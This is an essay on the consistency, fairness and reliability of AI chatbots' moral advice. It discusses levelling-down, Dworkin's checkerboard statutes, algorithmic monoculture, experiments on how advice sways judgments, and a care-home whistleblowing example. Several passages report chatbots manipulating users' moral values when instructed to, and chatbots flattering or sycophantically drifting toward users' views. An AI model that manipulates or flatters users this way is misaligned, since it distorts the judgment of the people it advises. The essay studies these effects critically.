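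Even a sound complaint of unfairness does not show how to fix the problem. An advisor can satisfy the maxim by giving everyone equally good or equally bad advice. This resembles the philosopher Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, though it would help nobody.

The philosopher John Broome accepts a consequence of this kind. He thinks people with equal claims have been treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount of a good, "however large or small the amount may be", as quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*. He can accept this because he thinks other things matter besides fairness. Developers face a mild version of the problem when they release an update to some users before others. If the new version gives better advice, people in similar cases will get different advice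 for a few weeks. The company could prevent this by keeping everyone on the old version, but hardly anyone would want that.

### Speaking with one voice

Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, gave a different reason for uniformity. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he considered a compromise that would forbid abortion for women born in even years and allow it for women born in odd ones. Most people recoil from such "checkerboard" statutes, as he called them, but Dworkin thought this was hard to explain. Someone who believes that abortion is murder should prefer a law that prevents half the murders to one that prevents none, and the compromise gives both sides some influence. He concluded that people value what he called integrity, which requires the state to act on one coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right. *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*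 (Marmor 2004) quotes Dworkin as saying that lawmakers must try to make "the total set of laws morally coherent".

A chatbot that samples its answers can closely resemble a checkerboard statute. If it tells 70% of people in Clara's position to apologise and the other 30% that they need not, it divides them by chance, much as the statute divides women by year of birth.

Philosophers dispute Dworkin's argument even for states. Westmoreland rejects the claim that only integrity condemns checkerboard laws. Ordinary justice may be enough, since a year of birth is no reason to prosecute one woman and not another. Marmor denies that integrity in legislation is an important ideal. One reason to agree is that a parliament where several groups have real influence will probably pass laws that don't fit together perfectly.

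A chatbot also lacks the features that make integrity a plausible duty for states, which compel people to obey and claim to act in their name. A chatbot can't compel Clara to apologise, and she can always ask a different one. It doesn't speak for her community either. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that because models draw on so many sources, their advice lacks the prescriptive force that any specific community would recognise as adequate. Integrity therefore gives the developer of a general chatbot only a weak reason to make its advice consistent across users, much like a newspaper's reason not to print contradictory replies in its advice column.

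The reason is much stronger when an institution authorizes a chatbot to speak for it. If a university's official chatbot tells one student that sharing notes is fine and another that it is cheating, the university has in effect adopted a checkerboard rule.

### Errors that everyone shares

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2022) think that uniformity can be a bigger problem than arbitrariness. If one employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces, they argue, this does not in itself wrong the people it excludes, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. Rejecting people for their race is wrong, but not because it is arbitrary. An arbitrary rule becomes a problem when every employer uses it. Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the companies in the Fortune 100 used the same software to screen applicants.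 Someone whom the software misjudges cannot escape the error by applying to another company that uses it.

Their remedy is to add randomness. Several screening programs may be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so that one rejects Alice and another rejects Juan, although both are well qualified. If the software picks one of these programs at random for each decision, Alice and Juan will both get some interviews, and employers will lose little or nothing.

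Moral advice can also exclude the people it is about. Suppose Omar has stopped gambling and asks five relatives for a small loan each. They ought to agree, but each first asks a chatbot and does what it says. The chatbot has a 10% chance of wrongly telling each relative to refuse. The table compares errors that occur independently in each conversation with an error that all five conversations share.

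| | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful refusals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that nobody refuses | 59% | 90% |
| Chance that all five refuse | 0.001% | 10% |

If Omar needs all five loans, he is better off with the shared error. But if one loan would be enough, he is worse off, because the shared error makes him 10,000 times as likely to get nothing. Making a chatbot repeatable without making it more accurate moves people like Omar from the first column to the second.

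Shared errors are also harder to notice. If the relatives got different advice, they might discover the disagreement when they talked, and then reconsider. Five identical answers look like confirmation, even though they all come from one source. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who received advice from several AIs, warns that people can mistake fluent, unanimous advice for reliable advice. It found that even one dissenting AI encouraged participants to reconsider.

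A shared advisor can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the judgment it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that hire one person each, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. In a simplified example, three candidates are worth 100, 20 and 0 to either firm, and every ranking is either correct or exactly backwards. A firm's own ranking is correct 80% of the time, and the algorithm's 88%.

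- If both firms use their own rankings, both are correct 64% of the time, and they hire the two best candidates, worth 120 in total. One is correct 32% of the time, and they hire the best and the worst, worth 100. Both are backwards 4% of the time, and they hire the two worst, worth 20. The average is 109.6.
- If both use the algorithm, they hire the two best 88% of the time and the two worst 12% of the time. The average is 108.

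If the firms rank candidates separately, they miss the best one only when both are wrong, but if both use the algorithm, they miss her whenever it is wrong. Yet neither firm has a reason to give it up. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm can expect to hire a candidate worth 54 if it does the same, and about 52 if it relies on its own ranking. If its rival doesn't use it, the figures are about 60 and 55.

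It is unclear how large such losses are in practice. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples the loss is about 4%, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm can match or beat many separate ones if it combines their rankings. Developers could similarly combine the verdicts of several chatbots, but this would help less if the chatbots tended to make the same mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues found on finance questions.

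The result also depends on competition, because two firms cannot hire the same person. Most moral advice involves no such competition, since Clara's apology does not use up anything Omar needs.

### Whether AI advice makes people more alike

A shared advisor could also change what people value, so that they would make the same mistakes even when they didn't consult it. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes a worry about "value homogenization", in which AI reinforces the dominant moral outlook and marginalises others.

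Models seem to draw on fewer values than people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared human and AI responses to real dilemmas from an online forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values models mentioned, but 35.2% of those people mentioned. However, Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models relied on different moral values from one another as well as from people, and that these differences grew as the models became more capable.

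A chatbot can change users' moral judgments if its developer sets out to, though users do not necessarily adopt a model's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot did not change their judgments.

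Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. Before one of the writing tasks, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. People who had talked to a chatbot gave personal goals, especially success and status, 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight than the readers did, on a scale based on six-point ratings. The shift was in the same direction for all three chatbots, but it had faded by the next task. Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in participants' advice or in the direction of their values. Because the comparison group also read AI text, the study cannot show how AI advice compares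 with none.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without AI. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and for some of the decisions they then talked to a chatbot. Without a chatbot, people leaning in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and the effect did not differ significantly between moral decisions and others. Of 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

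This convergence is not necessarily bad. Part of it seems to come from people being better informed, since the chatbot also made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. It is also a convergence in people's choices, which can change without their moral views changing.

The convergence nearly disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people's opinions barely moved when they debated a chatbot, while the chatbot's moved enough to roughly halve the gap between them. A chatbot that drifts towards each user's opinion is unlikely to make its users think alike, but one that gives everyone in the same position the same answer, as consistency requires, might have more influence on what they collectively believe. None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use, so they cannot show how large that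 influence would be.

### When everyone should not get the same answer

Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, but nobody can divide a kidney. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) explains that he would use a weighted lottery instead. Patients with equal claims would get equal chances, and a patient whose claim was twice as strong as the other's would get a two-thirds chance. Critics object to weighted lotteries, but even someone who thinks the stronger claim should win can favour tossing a coin when the claims are equal.

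When patients have equal claims to treatment, a chatbot that advises hospitals can choose between them only by chance or by something irrelevant. If it always chose the patient whose surname came first in the alphabet, its advice would be repeatable, but people called Zhang would keep losing in every hospital that used it. It should instead tell every hospital to draw lots, so that the advice is the same everywhere but different patients win.

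Randomness also helps when many people act on the same advisor's recommendations at once. Suppose 200 people each have £100 to give away, and a hospice and a food bank could each put about £10,000 to good use. Both are good choices for any one donor. But if a chatbot recommends the hospice to everyone, the hospice gets £20,000 and the food bank gets nothing. If the chatbot picks at random each time, each charity gets about £10,000.

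The other 199 donors' choices are relevant, but a chatbot that answers each donor in a separate conversation cannot know them. The developer can allow for this by setting in advance how often the chatbot suggests each charity. If the hospice could use three times as much money as the food bank, the chatbot should suggest the hospice to three-quarters of the donors. It should also tell all of them that either charity would be a good choice.

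## How far to rely on a consistent advisor

Someone who has tested a chatbot and never caught it in a contradiction may be tempted to argue:

1. A reliable moral advisor is consistent.
2. This chatbot is consistent.
3. So this chatbot is a reliable moral advisor.

Reliable advisors are consistent, but inferring that a consistent chatbot is therefore reliable is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy shows the same weight each time you put the same bag of flour on it, just as an accurate scale does. The premise that reliable advisors are consistent supports only the conclusion that an inconsistent chatbot is not a reliable advisor. Krügel and colleagues argued this way from ChatGPT's contradictory answers. They also wrote that ChatGPT could improve its users' judgment with consistent moral advice, which is true only if the advice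 is also good.

Inconsistency is a useful warning sign, but an advisor that occasionally contradicts itself may still be right more often than one that never does.

### How far advice moves people

In December 2022, Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents and showed each a trolley dilemma with one of ChatGPT's answers, which argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that the same answer came from a moral advisor. They analysed responses from only the 767 people who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was.

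A follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), reports that the advice reversed the majority judgment on the footbridge case. Among people who knew that ChatGPT was advising them, 63% thought it right to push the stranger if ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, and 25% if it had argued against. When the advice was attributed to a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice also shifted judgments on the switch case. These effects may be inflated, because people who ignored the advice were presumably more likely to fail the check and drop out of the analysis.

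When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. The paper concludes that people underestimate the advice's influence, but the 80% figure does not show this by itself. The gap between 63% and 25% implies that at least 38% of people would follow ChatGPT's advice in either direction. If ChatGPT advises each way half the time, about half of them, or 19% of all participants, end up with a judgment they would not have reached alone. The other 81% could truthfully answer yes.

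The better evidence is what participants said they would have thought without advice. The advice was assigned at random, so these answers should have been much the same in every group. But people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have favoured it anyway. They also thought other people were easier to sway, estimating that only 67% of the others would have made the same judgment without advice.

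The follow-up experiment, in May 2023, tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible. Krügel and colleagues gave some participants the full answer and others only the sentence containing the recommendation. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people analysed thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
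| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made the advice seem more plausible but didn't make people more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people seize on any advice to escape a hard choice and find it plausible afterwards. That may be right, but the footbridge case is a weak test of whether arguments matter, because participants who read only the recommendation could easily think of the usual reason themselves, that five lives outweigh one. A less familiar argument might have had more effect.

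Neither experiment included people who got no advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added such a group in Japan. Of 111 people without advice, 50.5% approved of turning the switch and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Ikeda gave other participants advice written by GPT-4, which they believed came from either ChatGPT or an expert. The advice changed judgments on the switch case but had no detectable effect on the footbridge case.

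The people without advice came from a separate, earlier survey, so the comparison with them is imperfect. Ikeda's result still conflicts with the American ones, because advice for and against pushing should have produced different judgments whatever people thought beforehand. With about 110 people in each group, a gap of 38 percentage points would have been hard to miss. Ikeda suggests that logical advice has little effect on judgments driven by negative emotion, and that this may be especially true in Japan.

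Ikeda also found that people who worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to change their answers. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of this worry raised the odds of a change after AI advice by about 35%, while trust in AI made no detectable difference. However, Ikeda measured change against the answer people said they would have given without advice, and the American experiment gives reason to doubt such reports.

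### Why users seldom notice a contradiction

None of these participants saw ChatGPT contradict itself, because each read only one answer. Ordinary users are in much the same position. If a chatbot would recommend reporting a colleague in 70% of conversations and keeping quiet in 30%, a person who asks once cannot discover the split. Asking the same question in three new conversations gives a 63% chance of seeing both answers, and asking in five gives an 83% chance. If the split were 95% to 5%, three conversations would reveal both answers only 14% of the time.

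People who see several answers may not become more cautious. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), one participant noticed conflicting advice about work-life balance. Another said that seeing several answers increased their trust because it let them find information they approved of. A user who reads a chatbot's answers this way can find support for what they already wanted to do.

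*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model even when it was wrong, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this overreliance. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites research by Kim and colleagues which found that people were largely sensitive to whether a model's responses were consistent, but less sensitive to whether they were correct.

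People can even prefer the wrong kind of consistency. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, described a case in which a bomber will spare an office if James kills one innocent colleague. In one variation James became Julie, and in another the number of people saved rose from five to 1,000. The 377 participants compared four advisors:

- One always said that James or Julie should kill the colleague.
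- One always said that they should not.
- One said no at first but yes when 1,000 lives were at stake.
- One said no at first but yes when James became Julie.

Participants sensibly trusted the last advisor least, but they trusted the one that always said no most. They trusted the advisor that responded to the number of lives no more, to a significant degree, than the one that always said yes. Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisors more than those that change their minds, even for good reasons. The results clearly support this only for the advisor that always said no, and participants may have trusted it because it said no to killing. Still, a developer who wants people to trust an advisor would have little incentive to make it responsive.

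Distrust of machines offers only limited protection. In other studies by Myers and Everett, people said they trusted AI advisors less than human advisors who gave the same advice, yet Krügel and colleagues found that AI and human advisors influenced people about equally. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), people agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had made, whether or not it had. But participants had to guess the source, so some may have attributed a judgment to a machine because they disliked it. In dilemmas as personal as the footbridge case, participants agreed more with the AI's judgments and justifications than with people's.

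*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people trusted language models highly from the start and relied on them less only after getting feedback about their errors. Reliance finally fell to about the level of chance when participants were already very confident in their own answers and learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. Moral advice seldom comes with such feedback. Someone who reports a colleague on a chatbot's advice may learn what happened next, but nobody will tell them whether the advice was right.

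### What agreement is worth

A user who cannot look up the right answer can still ask the question in several wordings. How much they learn depends on whether right answers survive rewording more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' theorem gives the calculation:

P(right | agree) = P(agree | right) × P(right) / [P(agree | right) × P(right) + P(agree | wrong) × P(wrong)]

A user starts out 70% confident that the chatbot's answer is right, then rewords the question several times and gets the same verdict each time. If a right verdict would survive this test 90% of the time and a wrong one 60%, the user's confidence should rise to:

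(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 0.78

If wrong verdicts would also survive 90% of the time, the same agreement is no evidence that the verdict is right, and the user's confidence should stay at 70%.

Disagreement should change a user's confidence more than agreement does. If right answers survive the rewordings 90% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time, a user who was 70% confident in the original answer should become only 37% confident after one of the rewordings produces a different verdict. The test is therefore better at exposing doubtful advice than at confirming good advice.

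These survival rates are plausible. Zhang and colleagues' results on finance questions imply that about 93% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones were consistent across rewordings. Nobody has comparable figures for moral questions, because calculating them requires knowing which answers are right. The starting figure of 70% also has to come from other evidence, such as the chatbot's record on cases the user could check. A user who starts at 50% would reach only 60%.

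Extra rewordings of a question bring diminishing returns. Suppose a user starts out 70% confident in a chatbot's verdict, and half of the chatbot's wrong verdicts come from a fixed bias that rewording doesn't affect. Agreement across rewordings can then raise the user's confidence to at most about 82%, even if the chatbot never changes a right verdict.

Rewordings that would expose a likely mistake make better tests. If flattery is the main danger, the user can tell the story from the other person's side. A flattering verdict might stay the same only 20% of the time. If so, an unchanged verdict would raise the user's confidence in it from 70% to 91%. Ten polite paraphrases from the user's own side might leave that confidence at 70%.

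### Whether to report a colleague

Nadia works nights in a care home. She has discovered that her colleague Ben signed for two checks on a resident that he never made. The resident came to no harm. Nadia believes that residents' safety comes before loyalty to colleagues, but also that people deserve a chance to explain themselves. She asks a chatbot six times whether she should report Ben, each time in a new conversation and with different wording. One version asks whether she should keep quiet, and another tells the story as Ben might.

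If all six answers recommend reporting Ben, Nadia can stop worrying that the advice depends on her choice of words. She can also become somewhat more confident that she ought to report him. Whether this changes her decision depends on how bad she thinks each possible mistake would be. If she thinks an unjustified report would be three times as bad as unjustified silence, she should report him only if she is more than 75% confident, so a rise from 70% to 78% would change her decision. If she thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, she should report him at either level of confidence.

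Six identical answers can also share a factual mistake, because all six conversations rely on what Nadia knows. If Ben had swapped duties with a nurse who made the checks, all six answers would be wrong. The chatbot might also not know that Nadia's contract obliges her to report false records. She should check such facts herself before acting on the advice, even when the answers are unanimous.

Suppose instead that four answers recommend reporting Ben and two recommend talking to him first. Nadia should compare what the answers assume rather than treat them as votes. If the four assume that Ben is still skipping checks and the two assume a single bad night, she needs to find out which is true. If they assume the same facts but weigh them differently, the case may be close by her criteria. Either way, the split is a reason to prefer a step she can take back, such as asking the manager in confidence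 how the home handles false records. She shouldn't delay long, though, because a resident may be at risk tonight.

The answers might also depend on who tells the story. If the chatbot recommends that Nadia report Ben whenever she is the narrator, but have a quiet word with him whenever he is, its verdict depends more on who seems to be asking than on what Ben did. Nadia should then give little weight to either verdict, however often it was repeated. She can still use the considerations it raised, and she might learn most from the ones it mentioned only when Ben was the narrator. This test works only if Ben's version also asks whether Nadia should report him, not whether he should own up.

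### Authorities and sources of questions

Some philosophers think Nadia should not be looking for a verdict at all. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish two ways of learning from someone. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she defers to him, and her knowledge depends on his reliability. If he points at the window and she looks, he has helped her learn, but her knowledge depends on her own eyesight. An "authority machine" issues moral advice for users to follow, while an "inspiration machine" helps them make up their own minds.

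Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor has been classed as an authority machine, because it turns the user's values into recommendations without prompting the user to question those values. This is a little harsh, since they hoped surprising advice would lead people to rethink their principles.

Landes and colleagues give three arguments against deferring to others on moral questions:

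- Deference can provide knowledge but not understanding. Someone who knows that stealing from a friend is wrong, but not why, will struggle with a new case.
- People share a duty to reason about morality. Those who only follow authorities are free-riding on everyone else's thinking, and nobody will correct the authorities when they are wrong.
- Virtue takes practice. Taking moral advice on trust is like "skipping leg day at the gym".

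Landes and colleagues therefore prefer a Socratic assistant, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). The assistant asks users for their reasons, points out contradictions and vague concepts, and supplies relevant facts, but it has no list of values to apply and gives no verdicts. It might ask Nadia what she means by loyalty, and whether she would want a colleague to report her.

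Rodríguez‑López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, also favour this assistant, but they are less hostile to deference between people. They argue that doing the right thing matters as well as moral understanding. When a decision is urgent, or someone has good reason to trust an expert more than themselves, it can be wise to follow advice without understanding the reasons. This point is strong in Nadia's case because, if a resident is in danger tonight, the resident's safety matters more than what Nadia learns from thinking it through.

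Rodríguez‑López and Rueda also mention a man who often reacts rashly and regrets it once he has cooled down. His friend's immediate reactions match what he himself thinks a couple of days later, which gives him a good reason to trust the friend's judgment over his own in the moment. Users could test a chatbot similarly by checking whether they still agree with its advice after a few days. But the experiments by Krügel and colleagues suggest that people may agree later because they have adopted the chatbot's view as their own. Users should therefore write down their own judgment before they read its advice.

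Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend deference, but they do not extend that defence to machines. They call uncritical deference to AI undesirable, and say the Socratic assistant avoids the problem because it never tells users what to do.

Consistency matters most when someone treats an advisor as an authority. If Nadia intends to follow the chatbot's verdict without judging its reasons, consistency is her only protection against an answer that depends on chance or wording. She also needs evidence that the verdicts are usually right, since she will adopt any error the chatbot makes consistently.

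Consistent verdicts matter much less when someone uses the advisor as a source of reasons. A chatbot that argues for reporting Ben on Monday and against it on Tuesday might help Nadia more than one that makes the same case twice. Krügel and colleagues recommended asking chatbots for alternative arguments, and Landes and colleagues note that people can learn even from a speaker who knows nothing about the subject. In their example, Sonja finds a real mistake in her statistics because a colleague keeps joking that she has messed them up.

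Even so, a source of reasons should raise the same relevant considerations with everyone. If the chatbot asks Nadia only about the resident's safety and asks Ben only about his exhausting shifts, both may reason well and reach opposite conclusions, because each has thought about half of the case. The chatbot's choice of questions would have influenced them both, even though neither deferred to a verdict.

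The line between authorities and sources of reasons is also hard to maintain in practice. Landes and colleagues admit that a pointed question, such as whether you are *sure* you want the steak, can amount to a verdict. Users may also treat a list of reasons as a recommendation and follow whichever side sounds stronger. The experiments in which advice came without arguments suggest that many people can take advice without examining any reasons, so changing the chatbot's output will not by itself change how they use it.

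### Right answers for the right reasons

Even someone who wants only verdicts from an advisor has reason to care how it reaches them. Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, February 2026) distinguished moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. They consider competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale" (quoted in UAB Reporter, a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, 2026).

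Two imaginary advisors tell care workers whether to report colleagues. One recommends a report when a resident is at risk, and the other when the worker's message mentions a false signature. In the cases used to test them, a report is right exactly when a resident is at risk, and the two features are both present or both absent 95% of the time. The first advisor is therefore always right and the second is right 95% of the time, so they look almost equally good. After the care homes replace signatures with electronic tags, the two features match in only half of the new cases. The first advisor is still always right, but the second is now right only half the time.

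Repeating or paraphrasing Nadia's question would not distinguish these advisors, because every version would include both the risk and the signature. A tester has to separate the two, for example by asking first about a risk to a resident that involves no false signature, and then about a false signature on a form that affects nobody's safety. Haas and colleagues recommend tests like these, which vary relevant and irrelevant details independently. They also recommend unfamiliar cases, because models' training data probably includes the well-known dilemmas and commentary on them.

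It is reasonable to rely on an advisor with a long record of right answers, whatever produced them, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. An insurer doesn't need to know why a certain type of roof leaks to price insurance for it. But people often ask for moral advice because their situation is unusual, and then the record covers few cases like theirs.

Some evidence suggests that standard tests overstate how well models handle moral questions. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with non-experts and professional philosophers. The models generally outperformed the non-experts on standard ethical vignettes, which tend to highlight the morally important features. But when new scenarios buried those features among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at picking them out. Nadia's message to a chatbot,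 written at the end of a night shift, would be more like the new scenarios than the standard vignettes.

Joshua May, a philosopher and one of Haas's co-authors, does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. A fluent explanation would not prove him wrong, because the reasons it gives may have had no effect on the verdict. Advice that changes when the relevant facts change, and stays the same when they don't, would be better evidence of competence. We can test for this without deciding whether the machine understands anything.

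### Rules for a user and for an institution

For a minor question, such as how to word an apology, a single answer and some common sense will usually do. A person facing a serious decision can do more:

1. Write down your own judgment, and what matters most to you, before reading any advice.
2. Ask again in new conversations. Reverse the question in one of them, and tell the story from the other side in another.
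3. Change a fact that ought to matter. If Nadia writes that a resident died after a missed check and the chatbot still suggests a quiet word, its steadiness is a fault.
4. Ask for the best case against the advice, and check the facts on which each side depends.
5. If the decision is hard to undo, talk to a person who knows the situation or the rules that govern it.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest consulting more than one expert when experts may disagree. A second chatbot is a weaker check than a second person, because different models often make the same mistakes.

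An institution can test an advisor far more thoroughly than Nadia can. If her employer wants to give all its staff a chatbot for questions about reporting, it can use the criteria already in its policies and legal duties. Managers can write test cases that those criteria clearly settle, then write two variants of each, one that changes an irrelevant detail and one that changes a relevant detail. They should run the tests in the form staff will use, since a chatbot that does well on multiple-choice questions may answer differently in conversation. They should also repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model.

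The employer should also decide which answers people will review. Sending a manager only the inconsistent answers may save time, but it could miss most of the mistakes. At error rates like those on the finance questions, 1,000 answers would include 52 errors among about 900 consistent answers and 34 among about 100 inconsistent ones. Reviewing only the inconsistent answers would catch 34 of the 86 errors.

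Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of the consistent answers too. If they check 59 and find no errors, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such answers are wrong by the employer's own criteria. This assumes that the reviewers judge correctly and that future questions resemble those in the sample. If they find errors, the employer should look for a common cause, because a consistent advisor will give the same bad advice to the next person who asks.

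A named manager should remain responsible for the decisions, and both staff and Ben should be able to take a question to that manager without consulting the chatbot first. If the home disciplines Ben after a report that the chatbot recommended, he is entitled to reasons based on what he did, rather than on the consistency of the chatbot's advice.
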